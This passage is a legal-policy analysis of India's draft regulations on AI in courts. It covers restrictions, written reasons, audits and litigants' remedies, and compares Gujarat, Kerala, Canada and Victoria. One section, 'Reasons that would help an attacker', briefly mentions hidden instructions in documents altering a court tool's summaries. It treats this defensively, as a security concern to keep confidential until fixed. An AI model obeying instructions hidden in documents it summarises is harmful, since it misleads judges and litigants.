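An appendix to the charter sorts uses of AI by how much caution they need. It encourages using AI to improve case-law search, but expresses "the most extreme reservations" about profiling individuals in criminal cases and about showing judges their colleagues' decisions in a way that locks them into the majority's practice. India's draft has no equivalent to the second warning, even though a research tool that ranks the usual outcome first could lock judges into that practice without predicting anything.

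UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, consulted on draft AI guidelines for courts in 2024, revised them in May 2025 and published a final version at the end of that year. The draft called on judges to disclose when they use generative AI to draft text with legal consequences, and to put AI-generated words in quotation marks with a citation. Quotation marks would identify a pasted paragraph, but not an AI summary that shaped the judge's view of the facts without supplying any of the words.

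Legal systems differ on whether judges must disclose their use of AI. Colombia, which wrote its guidelines with UNESCO, requires judges and staff to disclose whether, how and with which tools they used AI in a decision. New Zealand does not require disclosure, and England does not generally require judges to describe their preparatory work. Brazil lets judges decide whether to mention AI in a decision but requires the court's system to log its use automatically. The Victorian Law Reform Commission recommended a public inventory of court tools instead of disclosure in each case. It reasoned that merely supportive uses do not affect outcomes.

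The shopkeeper could learn from an inventory that her court owns a summarising tool, but not that the judge used it on the driver's testimony. An inventory is enough for spell-checkers, but the Colombian rule is better for tools used on evidence. Brazil's log would at least let someone find out later whether a judge had used one.

### Does any other system presume in favour of AI?

None of the other systems in the table has a presumption in favour of adoption. The summaries in the Victorian Law Reform Commission's survey of court rules worldwide do not describe one either, although a summary could omit one.

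Illinois comes closest to a presumption in favour of adoption. Its Supreme Court's policy, in force since January 2025, authorises judges, court staff, lawyers and litigants to use AI as long as they comply with legal and ethical standards, and states that such use should not be discouraged. But the policy does not require courts to look for tools or to explain why they turn one down.

The Victorian Law Reform Commission used the same words when it recommended that guidelines state that supportive uses "should not be discouraged". The Supreme Court of Victoria chose weaker wording, saying that its ban on AI decision-making "does not prevent" supportive uses, which permits them without recommending them.

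Other systems encourage adoption through plans rather than rules. HMCTS has an AI Adoption Plan, which it describes as a roadmap for using AI responsibly and at the right pace. Dulal reports in *Nepal's courts embrace AI, keep judgment writing human* that Nepal's Supreme Court adopted a technology policy in July 2026 that introduces AI into judicial work in stages. The court's chief registrar promised "maximum use of technology", except in work that needs human judgment. But the policy also requires every AI system to be assessed for reliability, transparency and potential bias before anyone uses it. An official in Nepal with doubtful test results therefore has a reason to wait, even where Regulation 16, at least on the wide reading, would give an Indian committee a reason to approve the system.

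A plan can do more for adoption than a presumption can, because a plan comes with staff, money and dates. It is also easier to abandon, because no litigant or supplier can complain that HMCTS broke a rule if it drops a tool from its roadmap.

Public opinion may be one reason other courts have not gone as far as India. Niall cited a 2025 survey by the US National Center for State Courts, in which 51% of respondents thought AI would hurt state courts by adding mistakes and making decisions harder to trust, and 31% thought it would make courts more efficient. A court that announced a presumption in favour of AI would have to justify it to that public. Indian opinion could well differ, particularly among people who have waited decades for a judgment.

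Kerala's experience suggests that a willing court can adopt AI quickly under a restrictive rule. Its district courts switched to AI transcription within four months of the High Court's policy. But they had a free product and an earlier pilot, so their experience doesn't show what reluctant courts would do, and those are the courts a presumption in favour of adoption is meant to influence.

### High Courts stricter than India's national draft

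Under Kerala's policy, the first in India, judges and staff are to avoid cloud-based services such as ChatGPT unless the High Court or the Supreme Court has approved them. According to Bar and Bench's *In a first, Kerala High Court issues policy for use of AI*, courts must record which tool they used each time and how a human verified the output. Reports of errors go to the principal district judge and then to the High Court's IT department. Kerala's guidelines contain no equivalent of the national draft's exemption from verification for written reasons.

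The Kerala High Court's policy covers the district judiciary but not the High Court itself. Jhalnia (2025), in *Bench and Bot*, objects that a High Court judge's mistake does more damage than a magistrate's. The objection is sound because High Court rulings bind the courts below. The national draft, once in force in Kerala, would cover both the High Court and the district judiciary.

Gujarat's policy does cover its High Court. It openly adopts a "restrictive stance", on the view that "even marginal expansion invites unacceptable peril to judicial integrity". It is stricter than the national draft in at least three ways:

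- AI may not sort, classify or summarise evidence, while the draft allows document summarisation with approval.
- AI may not compose a judgment "even if subsequently reviewed by a judge", so a human-in-the-loop does not cure the problem.
- AI may not draft, correct or summarise an office note, which is ordinary clerical work.

The policy permits using AI to improve the language of a draft judgment or to generate an outline for one, "subject to full judicial review and rewriting". But it also prohibits any direct or indirect use of AI in "judgment preparation", and its prohibitions override everything else in the policy. A judge who asks for an outline could therefore be doing something that the policy both allows and treats as misconduct. LiveLaw reported that Gujarat's chief justice, Sunita Agarwal, said the aim is to protect public trust and not to prohibit AI. Her statement supports a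 lenient reading, but the policy's text does not make that reading explicit.

The draft would not displace these policies by itself, because each High Court's chief justice chooses when it takes effect there. Gujarat's policy has a firmer legal basis than the draft because it cites Articles 225 and 227 of the Constitution as its source of power. But clause 13 of the policy makes it subject to any direction or circular from the Supreme Court or its e-Committee. The Supreme Court could probably use that clause to change Gujarat's rules without waiting for a notification, though the draft is not yet a direction because it has only been published for comment.

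If Gujarat brought the whole draft into force, its extra safeguards would be the easiest part to keep. The Apex Body's standards are minimums, so judges could still be required to read the original before relying on a summary. That requirement would not bar any tool from court, but judges could no longer use being busy as an excuse for not reading the original.

The outright bans would be harder to keep. Gujarat's AI Committee could still decline to approve software that summarises testimony, but it would have to give written reasons under Regulation 16, and a general fear of over-reliance might not be enough. A better reason would be that nobody has measured what the summaries omit. The ban on using AI to correct office notes would be much harder to justify, and getting Gujarat to reconsider it could be one of the presumption's more useful effects.

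The Punjab and Haryana High Court would face the same question about legal research, which the draft lists as a permitted use subject to approval. The court's directive names general products such as Gemini and ChatGPT. The court could easily explain a restriction limited to those products, because judges might disclose case details to an outside company or rely on invented precedents. It would need a different reason to restrict a closed research tool that links every answer to a real judgment.

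The draft would also tighten some of these policies. Gujarat's policy requires research assistants to tell the judge when they have used AI, but does not require anyone to tell the parties. Regulation 43 of the draft would require that disclosure for some uses.

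## What should written reasons for restricting AI contain?

Regulation 16(2) of the Supreme Court of India's draft requires anyone who restricts an AI tool, or refuses to permit it, to record their reasons in writing. The restriction must also be reasonable and match its purpose, applying "to such extent so as to address the concern identified". This regulation could make Gujarat's AI Committee explain its bans.

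### What Regulation 16(2) leaves open

It is unclear who must write the reasons. For an ordinary application, the AI Committee would write them, as it grants permission. But the AI Secretariat can refuse a request for expedited approval, and a chief justice can restrict a tool by circular under Regulation 55. The natural reading is that whoever imposes the restriction must explain it.

The draft doesn't require anyone to publish the reasons. A court's AI Register lists the tools it has approved, and a High Court's annual report covers the tools in use, so refused tools need not appear in either. A committee could therefore comply by keeping its reasons in an internal file. National Law University, Jodhpur wants courts to post directions under Regulation 55 on their websites, which would make a chief justice's circular public but not a committee's refusal. Section 4(1)(d) of India's Right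 to Information Act, 2005 helps a little, because it requires public authorities to give reasons for administrative decisions to the people affected. A supplier whose product the court refused would probably qualify, but a prisoner whose bail hearing might have come sooner with the tool would find it harder to show that the refusal affected them.

The wording also has a gap. The duty to give reasons covers both a restriction and a refusal, but only "such restriction" has to be reasonable. On a literal reading, a committee that refused a tool outright would need only written reasons, while one that allowed it with conditions would also have to show that its conditions were reasonable. The drafters are very unlikely to have meant to make the harsher decision easier to defend, so it makes more sense to treat a refusal as the widest kind of restriction.

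A judge's choice not to use an approved tool is a restriction only if it binds other people. A principal district judge who tells thirty magistrates not to use approved transcription software has restricted it. So has a judge who won't let a deaf litigant use court-approved speech-to-text software.

The remaining gap is how much evidence a restriction needs. Indian courts have dealt with similar questions for decades, though not about AI.

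### Why reasons matter, and why late ones rarely count

In *Kranti Associates* (2010), India's Supreme Court sent a case back to the national consumer commission for a reasoned decision, after the commission had dismissed a company's petition with almost no reasons. According to a summary by SCC Online (2022), a legal publisher, the Court held that written reasons restrain the arbitrary use of power, including administrative power, and reassure people that the decision-maker relied on relevant grounds. An AI Committee might refuse a good tool because a member dislikes the supplier. If the committee has to give written reasons, it can still refuse the tool, but it must find a respectable ground that others can test.

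The reasons can be short because approving software is administrative work, even when judges do it. Legal Perspectives' *Reasoning essential in every decision* (2010) quotes another Supreme Court ruling from that year, under which an administrative order must have a rational basis but need not be reasoned like a judgment.

The committee should put all its reasons in the original statement. The main authority is the Supreme Court of India's *Mohinder Singh Gill v. The Chief Election Commissioner* (1977), famous for its rule that a court must judge an official order by the reasons given in it, and that the official cannot add new ones later in an affidavit. Gill, a candidate in Punjab, said he was winning when a mob destroyed some of the ballot papers. The Election Commission cancelled the poll in the whole constituency and ordered a new one. Gill lost in the Supreme Court, which told him to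 bring an election petition.

Suppose a committee rejects a summarising tool as "unreliable", and the supplier challenges the decision. If the committee knew at the time that the tool sent case files abroad but left this out of its written reasons, its lawyer would struggle to rely on that fact in court.

The rule has exceptions. In its judgment on virtual currencies, the Supreme Court of India (2020) explained that a court may also consider facts that arose after the order where a larger public interest is at stake. A data leak discovered a month after a refusal could therefore support the refusal. The Court had also ordered the Reserve Bank to answer its critics point by point while the case was pending, and then counted the answers in the bank's favour. A committee can't rely on getting a similar chance to defend its decision later.

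### How much harm must the reasons show?

Indian constitutional law already has a test, called proportionality, for whether a restriction is reasonable. The restriction must serve a proper purpose, have a rational connection to that purpose, and be necessary, meaning that no milder measure would achieve the purpose equally well. Its benefits must also justify the burden it imposes. The Supreme Court of India applied this test in *Modern Dental College and Research Centre v. State of Madhya Pradesh* (2016), in which private medical and dental colleges challenged a state law that made them admit students through a common entrance test and centralised counselling. The court upheld the law.

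The Court added that judges should assess reasonableness from the standpoint of the general public, not that of the people restricted. For court software, this means judges should give little weight to a supplier's lost contract and a great deal to the extra weeks a prisoner waits for a hearing.

Proportionality applies to laws that limit constitutional rights, and a court has no constitutional right to use AI. Regulation 16(2) therefore doesn't clearly adopt the whole test. It does use the word "reasonable", and its limit on the extent of a restriction closely resembles the necessity requirement. The draft's wording gives less support for weighing a restriction's disadvantages against its benefits, although it would be odd to call a restriction reasonable without considering its disadvantages.

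The Reserve Bank of India lost a case about a restriction on technology because it could not show harm. In April 2018 it told banks to stop serving anyone who dealt in virtual currencies and to end existing relationships with them within three months. An industry association challenged the order in *Internet and Mobile Association of India v. RBI*. The Supreme Court agreed with the Reserve Bank on most points, including that it had the power to act, had not acted in bad faith and had considered the problem for almost five years. The court added that the Reserve Bank did not have to "write a thesis or to write a judgement".

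The bank's restriction failed on proportionality. The bank could act before harm occurred, but according to the passage quoted in Tax Management India's *Prohibition on dealing in Virtual Currencies* (2020), it had to show "at least some semblance of any damage" to the institutions it regulated, and it showed none. *Let's Trade Crypto* (Dewan and Naik, 2020) describes the restriction as out of proportion to the bank's concerns. The government had also not settled on a ban. Taxmann's *RBI Circular dated 6-4-2018 which directed banks and entities regulated by RBI* (2022) records that one official committee favoured regulation and that two draft bills took opposite positions.

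An AI Committee can learn two other things from the judgment. The Supreme Court refused to test the Reserve Bank's order by counting the countries that had or hadn't imposed similar bans. A committee should likewise not rely on a list of courts that prohibit AI summaries, although test results from those courts would be relevant. The Court also accepted that a milder measure is not an adequate alternative if it doesn't address the concern. The exchanges had introduced stricter identity checks, but these could identify customers without making the currency itself less anonymous.

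The Supreme Court of India applied the four-part test in *Akshay N Patel v. Reserve Bank of India* (2021) and upheld a later restriction by the same bank. During the pandemic, the bank had refused to let an Indian trader act as middleman in a sale of protective equipment from China to the United States. The underlying rule covered only goods that Indian trade policy barred from export or import at the time, so it would stop applying to protective equipment once the export ban ended. A restriction on AI could have a similar built-in limit.

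In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the US Supreme Court held that an agency cannot justify a decision merely by stating that there is "substantial uncertainty". It must explain what the available evidence shows and why that supports its choice. The case concerned the US road safety regulator, which in 1981 had withdrawn a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. Carmakers planned to fit belts that people could easily detach, and the regulator doubted that these would save many lives. The Court held the withdrawal arbitrary, partly because the regulator had never considered requiring airbags alone. *State Farm* doesn't bind any court's AI Committee, but a committee that gives only "AI is unreliable" as its reason for a restriction also fails to explain the evidence.

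### What a written statement should include

These authorities support most of the items in the table. The others are proposals, which a committee could ignore without breaking any rule.

| Item | Basis |
|---|---|
| The tool, its version and the use restricted | Required by the text, at least for the tool and use, because nobody can otherwise judge the restriction's extent |
| The concern | Required by the text |
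| The evidence for the concern | Implied by case law, mainly the virtual currency judgment |
| Milder measures considered | Implied by case law, mainly *Modern Dental College* |
| Scope and duration | Scope required by the text; duration proposed |
| The delay or access forgone | Implied by case law, less firmly, through the weighing of costs |
| What would lift the restriction | Proposed |
| Who decided, and when they will review it | Proposed |

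A restriction's duration and review date matter more for software than for most things that courts regulate. If a committee refuses a tool in March, the supplier may have replaced that version by September. Without a review date, the refusal could continue to block a much better product.

A condition for lifting the restriction gives the supplier a target and makes it harder for the committee to invent a new objection each time the software improves. The supplier may tune its product to pass the test, so the committee should run the test on files the supplier hasn't seen.

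When committees give reasons for restricting AI, they are most likely to leave out the disadvantages of refusing it. Slaw's column on AI in decision-writing argues that any ban on technology that might improve access must take full account of the people who can't get justice now. Those people are rarely present when a committee decides.

### Two refusals of the same tool

A High Court's registry might want software to summarise bail files for district court judges. If the software also estimated whether the applicant would abscond, Regulation 20 would ban it, and the committee would need to write only one sentence citing the ban.

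Bail files can be hard for software to read. SCC Online's *Artificial Intelligence in Trial Courts* (2026) describes Indian trial records in regional languages that are often handwritten, badly preserved or full of corrections. Software that converts images into text makes mistakes on such pages. Even an accurate transcription can mislead, because an officer may explain only in oral evidence why a document has no date.

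The committee could refuse the software like this:

> The Committee has considered the application. Artificial intelligence is unreliable and may make errors. In the interests of justice, the Committee refuses permission to use the software to summarise bail files.

This statement deserves about two marks out of eight. It gets one for identifying the tool and the use, although it omits the version. It gets half a mark for a vague concern and another half for naming the decision-maker without a review date. It includes no evidence, no alternatives and no account of the disadvantages of refusing. The reason is also too broad because the committee could use the same words to refuse a translation tool or a spell-checker. If the committee had already approved either of those, it would have to explain why unreliability mattered only in this case.

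A better refusal might read as follows, with invented figures:

> The AI Committee refuses permission to use version 2.1 of the software to summarise bail files in the district courts. The software may still summarise published judgments.
>
> In a test on 200 closed files, the summaries omitted a fact on which the bail order relied in 18 cases (9%). Judges who read the same files in the time available on an ordinary day missed such a fact in five (2.5%). All 18 files contained handwritten pages. An omission of this kind can keep someone in jail who should be released.
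>
> The Committee considered making judges check every summary against the file, but this used up nearly all the time saved. It also considered allowing the software for fully typed files, but only 20 of the 200 were fully typed, which is too few to show that it is safe.
>
> Refusal gives up a saving of about ten minutes per application, or 500 hours of judges' time a month. Some applicants may wait longer in jail.
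>
> The Committee will allow a trial in live cases if, on at least 500 new files, the summaries miss such facts no more often than judges do. This refusal lasts until 1 September 2027, when the Committee will review it even if nobody applies.
>
> AI Committee of the High Court, 1 March 2027

This statement earns all eight marks, and a reader can disagree with it. The registry might argue that the software made no omissions in the 20 typed files. The committee could reply that a tool that made omissions in 14% of typed files would still have about a 5% chance of passing a test that small.

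A critic could also attack the test because it counted only facts that the original judges had relied on. If a judge had overlooked something important, the test would not show whether the software would have caught it. The first statement contains too little detail for such a specific argument.

Regulation 20 bars testing on personal data without prior approval, so the committee would have to approve the use of the old bail files before the test began.

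### A Canadian tribunal's ban

The Canadian Human Rights Tribunal, which hears discrimination complaints under federal law, has a restriction that can be tested against the list. According to its *Practice Direction*, members "do not use AI to write decisions or analyze evidence". The tribunal announced this in autumn 2024, and the American College of Trial Lawyers' *Canadian Guidelines Regarding Trial Lawyers Use of AI* (2026) still listed the direction in February 2026.

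The tribunal has no duty to meet Indian standards, and a practice direction for litigants does not usually contain a full defence of a policy. The tribunal may have fuller reasons that it hasn't published there.

| Item | What the direction provides | Mark |
|---|---|---:|
| Tool and use | All AI, for writing decisions and analysing evidence | 1 |
| Concern | "Adjudication is a human responsibility" | 1 |
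| Evidence | None for this restriction | 0 |
| Milder measures | None mentioned | 0 |
| Scope and duration | Two tasks, with no end date | ½ |
| Delay or access forgone | Not mentioned | 0 |
| What would lift it | Not mentioned | 0 |
| Who decided, and review | The tribunal, with no review date | ½ |

The total is three out of eight, but the zero for evidence is partly unfair. The direction warns litigants that AI can invent legal sources, but its reason for restricting members is a principle, not a prediction about errors. If parties are entitled to have a person weigh their evidence, using software instead would violate that entitlement even if the software made no errors. When a restriction is based on a principle, the statement should explain how the specific use violates it, because test results can't settle whether it does.

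That explanation is easy to give for analysing evidence, which is a large part of deciding a case, but harder to give for writing. Slaw's column suggests thinking of the two sides as the first and second parties to a dispute, the adjudicator as the third, and technology as a "fourth party" that can help the adjudicator without taking over the job. On that view, it might be acceptable for software to draft an explanation of a decision the adjudicator has already made.

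The best defence of the ban on using AI for writing comes from SCC Online's article on trial courts, which observes that a judge dictating a judgment sometimes begins to doubt whether it is on the right track. If writing is part of how judges test their conclusions, giving that work to AI could change some results. The tribunal could have given that reason in a sentence. The same reason would not justify banning AI from correcting the grammar of a finished text, if the direction was meant to go that far.

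Other Canadian bodies have filled some of the gaps:

- Tribunals Ontario's *Practice Direction on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Tribunal Proceedings* contains nearly the same ban but promises to monitor the use and impact of AI and adjust the direction when necessary.
- The Canada Agricultural Review Tribunal bars members from using AI to analyse evidence or write reasons, but allows it for editing and translation.
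- The ERC, a federal review body, names its concerns, including invented authorities and deepfakes, and avoids generative AI only "for the time being".

None of these additions takes more than a few sentences.

It is hard to estimate how much delay, if any, the Canadian Human Rights Tribunal's ban adds. Slaw's column reports that parties waited an average of 200 days for the tribunal to assign an adjudicator. A purely procedural ruling in a bus driver's case came 15 months after the last oral hearing. Since 2019 the tribunal has ruled on whether discrimination took place in fewer than ten cases a year on average. Drafting software could shorten the wait for a decision after a hearing, but it would shorten the wait for an adjudicator only if members used the time they saved to take on more cases. The tribunal could record how long members spend writing to find out how much time the software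 might save.

The ban on analysing evidence would probably satisfy the list if the tribunal added another paragraph of explanation. The ban on writing would need its own reason, and the tribunal would have to explain why a narrower rule like the Canada Agricultural Review Tribunal's would not be enough.

### Boilerplate and small courts

Committees may respond to the duty by copying the same paragraph into every refusal. The Supreme Court held in *Kranti Associates* that "rubber-stamp reasons" don't amount to a just process. If a statement still makes sense when the tool's name is replaced with another, it probably isn't about that tool. Committees can standardise the headings, but they have to write the concern and the evidence afresh for each refusal.

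The High Courts' AI Committees would do most of the work of preparing written reasons, leaving less for small courts to write. Under Regulation 33, those committees also serve state tribunals. But a busy court still can't ignore the duty to give reasons. In a 2010 tax case, the Supreme Court of India acknowledged the growing burden on the courts but still criticised a High Court for rejecting a petition in a "cryptic order".

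Testing the software would take longer than writing reasons. If two judges each spent half an hour per file on 200 bail files, the test would take 200 hours of their time. That is a lot for a small committee, but less than half the time that the software in the invented case would save in a month if it worked. High Courts could share results through the Centre of Research and Excellence that the draft would create to keep a central record of evaluations, though a test on Tamil files would reveal little about how well the software handles Odia ones.

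The length of the statement should depend on the stakes. A committee could refuse a dashboard of case totals in three sentences. The full list is worth the effort when a refusal may prolong many people's cases or when other courts are likely to copy it.

### Reasons that would help an attacker

Suppose a committee refuses a tool because anyone can change its summaries by hiding instructions in a document. Publishing the details could expose every other court that uses the tool. The committee should publish the general concern and put the technical details in a confidential annex. It should write the annex at the time of the decision, since *Mohinder Singh Gill* makes it risky to add reasons later. Once the supplier has fixed the flaw, the committee can publish the annex.

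The draft partly supports this approach. It requires courts to report AI incidents to one another and allows parts of the AI Register to be withheld for security reasons. But an AI Committee could also cite security to hide an embarrassing or badly reasoned decision. In *Madhyamam Broadcasting* (2023), the government had refused to renew a television channel's licence and had shown its reasons only to the judges, in a sealed cover. The Supreme Court held that this was unfair to the channel, and that the government could not assert national security without supporting facts. An AI Committee should likewise have to explain why disclosure would be dangerous, and let a judge who reviews the refusal read the annex.

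### Judges who would rather not use AI

A duty to explain every restriction could put pressure on individual judges. If a registrar kept asking why a judge had not opened the approved summaries, the judge might start relying on them to avoid the argument. Regulation 4, which protects the independent exercise of judicial authority, is a good reason to read Regulation 16(2) as covering only restrictions on other people. The drafters could settle the point by adding that judges need not explain their own decision not to use a tool.

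Under this exemption, half the judges in a district could quietly avoid a good transcription tool. Litigants in their courtrooms might wait longer, and nobody would have to explain why. The court could still survey judges anonymously about what is wrong with the tool, and would probably get more honest answers than if it made them write formal reasons.

A ban won't stop every judge from using AI. Slaw's column warns that those who use it secretly may choose free public chatbots, which can be more dangerous than a tool the court has checked. A committee that refuses a tool should therefore include what judges will use instead in its account of the refusal's drawbacks.

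### When the risk is grave and the evidence thin

Requiring evidence of harm could force courts to wait until software has hurt someone before restricting it. The virtual currency judgment does not require this, because it allowed the Reserve Bank to act before harm occurred. The bank had also watched the trade for years and could not show any damage to the institutions it regulated. A committee considering a new tool has not had years to observe it, so it should be able to rely on a test using closed case files, a failure in another court or a convincing account of how the harm would happen.

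Evidence about rare harms is unavoidably thin. Suppose a software error wrongly keeps someone in jail in one of every 1,000 bail files. A test on 200 files would have about an 82% chance of finding no such error. The committee would need to test about 3,000 files to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the district courts hear 3,000 bail applications a month, the error would wrongly keep about three people in jail each month. A clean result on 200 files is therefore weak evidence of safety, and a committee can reasonably refuse the software on that ground.

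Written reasons that rely on a rare but serious risk should have to include the arithmetic and compare it with the risk without the software. Someone can imagine a rare disaster for almost any tool, even one that prints hearing notices. If tired judges already make the same mistake in two files out of every 1,000, and the software makes it less often, refusing the software would keep more people in jail than using it would.

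Thin evidence can justify a restriction if the harm is serious and hard to undo, and the committee explains in its statement how the harm could happen, sets a short time limit and plans how to find out more. For the bail software, the committee could refuse its use in live cases for six months while running it on 3,000 closed files. If nobody has run the test by then, the committee should not renew the refusal on the same evidence without explaining why.

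## Should adopting AI need written reasons too, and who reviews either choice?

An AI Committee that refuses a tool must explain why in writing. Mishra and colleagues object that the Draft Regulations don't require the same when a committee approves one.

This is only partly true, because the draft, whose full text accompanies the Supreme Court of India's *Extension of time for submission of views/comments* (2026), requires reasons for some approvals. Under Regulation 19(2), the Appropriate Authority must record why it grants or refuses a use outside the list of eleven permitted uses. Under Regulation 11, it must record why it lets a court use an approved tool for a new purpose. It must also obtain an impact assessment before it approves any tool, under Regulation 35.

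The gap is that a committee need not explain why it approves a listed use, and the list includes most of what Indian courts do with AI, such as transcription, translation, legal research and document summarisation. A committee can therefore approve software to summarise witness statements without giving reasons, but must give them if it approves software to draft the court's press releases, which are not on the list.

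Regulation 19(2) also covers any use "not otherwise specifically approved". Read literally, this includes a listed use that nobody has approved yet, so every first approval would need reasons. But the list would then make no difference to the duty to give reasons, so the drafters probably meant only unlisted uses.

Regulation 11 encourages applicants to request broad purposes early, before anyone has experience of the tool. If a registry gets approval to translate judgments and later wants to translate testimony, the committee has to write reasons for the extension. The committee doesn't have to write reasons if the registry asks for both at the start.

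General law may fill part of the gap. The Right to Information Act requires that affected people be given reasons for administrative decisions, whether approvals or refusals. The Chennai shopkeeper could argue that this entitles her to know why the court approved the software that translated her documents. But if the committee wrote no reasons at the time, she would get reasons written afterwards.

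The imbalance is greatest on the thirty-day route for simple administrative tools. Regulation 35 applies to the Appropriate Authority, but the AI Secretariat grants these approvals. The Secretariat could arguably approve a tool without an assessment or reasons, but would need reasons to reject it. This is unlikely to do much harm, because these tools do not handle the parties' personal data.

### Does an impact assessment do the work of reasons?

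An impact assessment must cover a tool's purpose and training data, security, human review, redress for harm, and the risks of bias, error, hallucination and misuse. It does not have to cover alternatives, such as hiring another translator, or the tool's benefits, even though Regulation 16 favours tools that "demonstrably" have them. Mishra and colleagues add that the list of risks omits the loss or harm that an error may cause people.

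The registry or supplier that wants the tool will probably write the assessment, whereas the people who decide write the reasons. If the committee approves software that, according to the assessment, mistranslates 3% of Tamil documents, nobody can tell whether the members thought 3% was acceptable or did not read that part.

Reddy, who supports the presumption, would close part of this gap by requiring the assessment to record that some bias remains, apply the strictest limits where liberty or substantive rights are at stake, and name whoever certifies that the remaining bias is acceptable. The proposal comes close to requiring written reasons for adoption, but only about bias.

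Full reasons need not be long. An approval might read as follows, with invented figures:

> The AI Committee approves version 3.0 of the software for translating documents from Tamil into English in civil cases. Courts may not use it for oral testimony. In a test on 300 closed files, the software changed the meaning of an important sentence in nine files (3%), compared with six (2%) for court translators. The Committee accepts this difference because parties now wait about seven weeks for a translation, and either party may have a human translator check any passage free of charge. The evidence is not conclusive, and the Committee relies on the presumption in Regulation 16. This approval ends on 1 March 2028, or earlier if the supplier changes the model and the Committee has not tested the new version.

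A critic could reply that 300 files are too few, because the true gap between the software and the translators could be two or three times the observed gap. The committee might still be right to approve the tool, but the critic now has a specific claim to contest when the approval comes up for renewal.

### How would anyone discover a bad approval?

The draft contains several mechanisms that could reveal when an approved tool works badly. Under most of them, the findings go first to the people who approved the tool.

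| Mechanism | What it records | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled testing (Regulation 36) | Accuracy, fairness, security and fit with existing work, before full deployment | Appropriate Authority |
| AI Register (37) | Approved tools, with their purposes, suppliers, conditions, assessments, audits and incidents | The public, within limits set by data protection, confidentiality and security |
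| Audits (38) | Technical, legal and ethical checks, at least once a year | Appropriate Authority, then the register |
| Incident database (39) | Errors and harm, their causes and the remedies | AI Secretariat, which shares its findings with other High Courts and the Apex Body |
| Annual report (45) | Summary of tools, audits, incidents and compliance | Apex Body and the public |

Controlled testing is optional, and the register doesn't have to include the results. A litigant could learn that a court had approved a tool without learning that it had failed half its tests. The register also has no entry for the committee's reasons. It must document the "records" of impact assessments, which could mean the full assessment or just a line with its date. The Appropriate Authority decides what the register looks like, so it could require full assessments and test results without amending the regulations.

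The incident database relies on officers to report errors in the tools they supervise. But Regulation 8 makes officers answerable for decisions they reach with AI, which gives some of them a reason not to report errors. Aviation has had a similar problem, and since the 1970s American pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations to a system run by NASA have had some protection from penalties. Meshram and Kumar (2026), in *Analyzing Liability In 2026 Draft Regulations For Using Artificial Intelligence In Courts*, propose protecting officers who use an approved tool in good faith and follow the required procedures. They defend this as fair, but it would probably also produce more reports.

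Regulation 45 covers High Courts, tribunals and commissions but not the Supreme Court, whose tools would presumably appear in the Apex Body's own annual report. LiveLaw reported that the Supreme Court Advocates-on-Record Association wants audits of SUPACE, SUVAS and live transcription. The draft, by contrast, gives the AI Secretariat a year to review existing tools.

### Independent audit

The same hierarchy would build, approve and audit the tools, so an auditor in the AI Secretariat who found a serious fault would have to report it to the committee that had approved the tool. If a committee of the Apex Body had developed the tool, the auditor would be criticising the body that sets the standards for every court.

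"In-house" more naturally means by the court's own staff, but a lawyer could argue that Regulation 38(2) still lets outside auditors work inside the building. The regulation bars sharing code or data with them only for an audit "outside the Court premises". The security-cleared auditors that Reddy proposes could work, where necessary, in the controlled environment that Regulation 36 would create. Mishra and colleagues would add conflict-of-interest rules. They also point out that most AI systems run in the cloud or on other outside computers, so an auditor confined to the court building might find little there to inspect.

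An outsider could learn a lot about a court's software without seeing its source code or anyone's case file. To check a translation tool, for example, a university could submit several hundred documents written for the purpose and have human translators judge the results. This would show how often the tool makes mistakes and in which languages, though not why.

High Courts could also test each other's tools. That would probably cost less than hiring auditors, but it would be less independent, because all the courts would follow the Apex Body's standards.

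### Who can challenge what?

The special remedy in Regulation 52 covers only harm from prohibited uses, but Regulation 53 preserves any other remedies the law provides. Those remedies are much more useful to some people than to others.

Suppose the shopkeeper told the wholesaler in a Tamil message that the stock had not come, and approved software leaves out the "not" when translating it. The officer who checks the translation misses the mistake, and the judge concludes that the shopkeeper received the goods and rules against her. Translation is a permitted use, so Regulation 52 doesn't help her unless she can show that this use was prohibited after all, for example because the software was opaque or the judge relied solely on its output.

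She can appeal, and the mistake in her case is easier to prove than an omission from a summary, because the Tamil original is in the file. But if she doesn't read English, she may not notice the mistake in time. She would usually have 30 to 90 days to appeal, depending on the court, after which she would have to ask the court to excuse the delay. Winning the appeal would not take the software out of use.

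Compensation is harder to get. Regulation 46 requires suppliers to indemnify the court for harm caused by defects in their software, but the shopkeeper is not a party to their contracts. Meshram and Kumar argue that the draft gives litigants harmed by court-approved tools no legal remedy, and they want the AI Secretariat and the approving authority to share liability. They overstate the gap, because the shopkeeper could appeal, take her grievance to the Apex Body, which can recommend action, or use any procedure a High Court creates under Regulation 52(2) for grievances about AI use. None of these guarantees her money, though, so shared liability has merit if the court pays as an institution. If committee members had to pay personally, they would have a strong reason to refuse useful tools.

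A litigant who is refused a tool has different problems. Suppose a deaf man wants live captions at his hearing, but the AI Committee has refused the captioning software. Regulation 52 does not apply, because refusing a tool is not a prohibited use. His best argument comes from section 12 of the Rights of Persons with Disabilities Act, 2016, which requires governments to ensure that disabled people can use the courts without discrimination. But a judge could order a stenographer to type the captions without overturning the committee's decision on the software.

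Someone who only wanted a faster hearing would find it harder to challenge a refusal to adopt an AI tool. A prisoner could rely on the right to a speedy trial, but he would have to show that the lack of that tool caused his delay, rather than absent witnesses or judicial vacancies. Even if he succeeded, the court would probably bring his hearing forward and leave the refusal in place.

The supplier of a rejected product is in a stronger position, because it knows about the refusal, has a claim to see the reasons and can probably afford a lawyer. It could ask the High Court to quash the refusal as arbitrary. But in *Tata Cellular v. Union of India* (1994), a case about a government tender, the Supreme Court held that judges should review how officials reached such a decision and not substitute their own. A supplier with a good case would therefore usually get a fresh decision rather than a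 contract. It would also be suing a potential customer before colleagues of the judges who had rejected its product.

So the supplier can use the committee's written reasons to protect its commercial interest, but the shopkeeper, who lost her case, may have none because the committee approved the tool that harmed her.

A general duty to explain adoption seems more likely to come from a revision of the draft than from a judgment. *Supreme Court Declines Plea Seeking Regulation Of AI Use* (Shrivastava, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the Court declined to hear a petition for guidelines on how India's central and state governments use AI, and asked the central government to consider the request. The petition did not concern the courts' own tools, so it is only indirect evidence.

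### Justifying adoption in Canada and Victoria

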